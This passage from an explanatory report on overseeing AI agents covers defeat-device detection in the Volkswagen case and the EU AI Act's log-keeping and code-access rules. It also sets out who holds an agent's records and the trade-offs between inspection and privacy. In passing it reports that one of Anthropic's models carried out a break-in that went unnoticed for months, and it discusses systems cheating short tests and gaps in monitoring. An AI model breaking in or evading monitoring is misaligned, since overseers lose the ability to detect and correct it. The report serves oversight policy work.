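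The researchers used whatever versions they could find, so the 44% is not an estimate of how many Volkswagens cheated. Their tool also detects only this one design. They found by hand that the Fiat 500X used a timer instead. Official tests are short, so a car can stay clean for about as long as a test lasts and then start polluting. The tool would miss that, but a road test of an hour or so could reveal it.

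Access depended partly on luck. The software came from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops and from hobbyists who modify their cars. The hobbyists also supplied the documents, which carried the copyright of the supplier Bosch. Regulators had a legal route, because US rules required carmakers to give the EPA a list of all software that adjusts emission controls, with what each item senses and a justification for it (ICCT, 2016). Most cars have some software like this, and much of it is legal. The list is useful only if the carmaker fills it in honestly.

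Outsiders could do the first part of this work because anyone can hire a car and drive it. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) later set out a seven-step method for detecting suspicious software from vehicle tests alone, and applied it to two Mercedes-Benz cars. Outsiders have less access to AI agents, since they can test an agent that a company sells to the public but not one that works inside somebody else's business.

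### What the law lets authorities see in AI agents

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities access to both behaviour and code, but most of the relevant duties have not started. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring or by the police. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Rule | Applies |
|---|---|
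| High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Companies must keep those logs for at least six months | From the same dates |
| The European Commission must publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale | By 2 September 2027 |
| The EU's AI Office can order some companies to give it access to their systems and preserve their data | Since summer 2026 |

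If a type of system was on sale before the date that applies to it, systems of that type are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The logging requirement is broad. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces the rule that the system's supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A business that uses the system has a similar duty, described in appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

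The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may be too short. Anthropic found a break-in by one of its models about seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence. Many agents also fall outside the duty to keep logs. It would cover the hiring agent from the previous section but probably not the shop's refund agent, even though the refund agent can pay out money.

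The European Commission's *Article 74* lets authorities request source code only if they need it to check that a high-risk system meets its requirements, and if tests and audits based on the company's data and documents have not been enough. Those requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the power has little use before then. In 2016 Giancarlo predicted that regulators elsewhere would copy the CFTC's plan. The European rule does give authorities access to code, but only as a last resort.

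*Article 74* also entitles authorities to the documents and data sets behind a high-risk system. It does not mention weights, though most of an AI agent's choices depend on them.

The AI Office has broader powers over companies that supply both an AI model and the system built on it. It can order them to explain the system and give access to it, and it can enter their premises, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. The office has had these powers for only a few months, so it is hard to predict how much it will use them.

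In the United States in late 2026, an authority that wants an AI company's code or logs normally needs the company's cooperation or a legal demand such as a subpoena. The CFTC, for instance, can still subpoena the code of a firm that trades with AI agents. But a subpoena cannot recover a log that nobody kept, and it does not help investigators who do not know whom to ask, like the Philadelphia police when they received the false tip.

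### Who holds the records of an agent?

Agents that do the same job can leave evidence in different places, depending on who runs them. Suppose one shop buys a refund agent from an AI company that runs the whole service, a second builds its own agent on a rented model, and a third downloads a model with published weights and runs everything on its own computer.

| | Run by the AI company | Built on a rented model | Run privately on open weights |
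|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | AI company | Shop | Shop |
| Weights | AI company | AI company | Shop, and anyone else who downloads them |
| Text sent to and from the model | AI company | Shop, and perhaps the AI company | Shop, if it keeps a log |
| Payments | Shop and its bank | Shop and its bank | Shop and its bank |

An AI company that runs the whole agent is best placed to supervise it. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for break-ins because it held them all. Outsiders depend on the company to look and report what it finds, although in Europe the AI Office could order the company to hand over its records.

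When a shop rents its model, no single party has all the information. If the second shop's agent starts refunding people who bought nothing, the AI company may have the conversations but no record of whether any money moved. The shop can see the money leaving but cannot examine the model, like the trading firms that used an outside supplier's software. European law partly addresses this for high-risk systems. Under a provision reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

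The third shop's agent runs on weights that anyone can download and study or test for as long as they like. But the shop can retrain its copy, so the weights in use may differ from the ones outsiders have studied. No AI company receives the conversations, so none can notice a pattern of fraud or cut off the agent's access to the model. The only complete log is on the shop's computer, and the shop can delete it.

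A shop has a name and an address, but an investigator may know neither for someone who runs an agent at home to defraud strangers. The AI Act's duties for users also do not apply to purely personal use. The investigator must then rely on the evidence that the agent leaves with others, such as a website's record of its visits or a bank's record of a payment. This position is similar to that of the engineers in West Virginia, but worse, because the engineers chose the roads and drove the car themselves, while a bank sees only what the agent happens to do there.

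### Trade secrets and privacy

Collecting code and collecting logs put different people at risk. If a regulator leaks a trading firm's code, the firm loses money, but if it leaks an email agent's logs, the people harmed include everyone who wrote to the agent's user, most of whom never agreed to be monitored.

Supervising behaviour also involves far more material than inspecting code. An inspector could read an agent's orchestration code once, at the company's office and under the kind of safeguards Giancarlo suggested, however many sessions used it. A company that handled a million sessions a day and kept the log of each for six months would hold about 180 million logs at any time. Nearly all would record nothing wrong, but each could embarrass someone or be used for blackmail.

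Code is less informative about agents than about smart contracts, so this is a weaker argument for inspecting agents' code and leaving people's conversations alone. An agent's weights matter more than its code, and they are much more dangerous to hand over, because anyone who steals a complete copy can run the model.

The loss of privacy from logs is easier to reduce. A company can keep less text and let investigators open a full transcript only when something in the list of the agent's actions looks wrong. It can also search the logs itself and report what it finds, which keeps private messages on its own computers but requires outsiders to trust the search. Some behaviour can be observed without any loss of privacy. For example, the engineers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust learned nothing about the cars' owners.
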